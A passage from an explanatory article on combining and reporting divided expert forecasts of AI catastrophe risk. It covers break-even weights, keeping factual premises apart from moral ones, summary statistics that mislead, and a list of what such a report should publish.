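If the measure costs $5 billion, both camps should support it, so no average is needed. If it costs $500 billion, the camps disagree, and the measure is worth its cost under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean.

Analysts can then report the break-even weight. The $500 billion measure pays for itself if the risk is at least 5%. If the minister gives the concerned camp a weight of w, her estimate of the risk is

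0.1% + w × 19.9%,

which reaches 5% when w is about 0.25. She doesn't have to decide exactly how likely each camp is to be right, only whether the concerned camp has at least a one-in-four chance.

The answer also depends on values. If the government valued avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, perhaps because it cared more about future generations, the break-even weight would fall to about 2%. The calculation assumes that both camps expect the measure to work equally well. If they don't, analysts should use each camp's own estimate of its effect.

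People who disagree about probabilities may still agree about priorities. Superforecasters and experts in the tournament differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction from AI, but both groups said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 divided among the risks. In the closing survey, however, superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear weapons when asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the risks.

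### Separating facts from values

Some of the disagreement isn't about probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An elicitation report could sort its experts' premises the same way.

A definition can make people seem further apart than they are. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave extinction perhaps a fifth of the probability he gave to extremely bad outcomes from AI. He would therefore look much less worried in a survey about extinction than in one about losing control to AI. But changing the definition doesn't always narrow the disagreement. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the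 two sides' medians were still 1% and 32%.

Moral views can also lead people with low risk estimates to support strict rules. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration considered a 1% risk high. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. Readers who saw only the label "sceptic" might expect both to oppose regulation. Organisers should ask separately how likely the event is and how much risk people would accept, and report the second answer as a policy opinion that needs no special expertise.

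### Statistics that mislead

All the usual summary figures can mislead when a panel is split. For the panel of 22:

| Statistic | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Anywhere from 0.1% to 20% | One extra panellist on either side would fix it at that camp's figure |
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | It would hardly change if the sceptics said one in a million instead of one in a thousand |
| Geometric mean | 1.4% | It would fall to 0.14% if the sceptics said 0.001%, and to zero if anyone said zero |
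| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 5.5–14.6% | It contains nobody's estimate |

The confidence interval around a panel's median can be narrow even when the panellists disagree. In the tournament, the interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 had an upper limit only about twice its lower limit, although individual answers varied far more.

Standard deviations can also be a misleading measure of disagreement. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader questioned the figures for extinction from AI by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, but the standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points, 26,000 times as large. An analyst at the institute confirmed the figure and called it a little misleading, because the answers were far from normally distributed. At least one superforecaster had initially answered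 21.9%.

### What to publish

A report on AI risk from a divided panel should include:

- **Every expert's first and final estimate**, without names but with the type of employer and level of experience. The Forecasting Research Institute published anonymised data and code from the adversarial collaboration, so this is practical even on a sensitive subject.
- **A chart with one row per expert**, on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, 0.1% and 0.0001% look the same.
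- **How the organisers recruited each camp**, with a warning if the sizes of the camps say nothing about how common each view is.
- **Why people changed their estimates**, separating arguments heard during the exercise from outside news.
- **What would change each camp's mind**, with the probability each gives to that event and the risk it would estimate afterwards.
- **The best decision under each camp's estimates**, and the break-even weight if the decisions differ.
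- **The formula and weights behind any combined figure**, placed next to the camps' separate estimates so that nobody can quote it alone by accident.

A one-sentence summary should give both views: "Eleven of the 22 experts put the risk at about 0.1% and eleven at about 20%." This is accurate, unlike "Experts put the risk at 10%", and not much longer.
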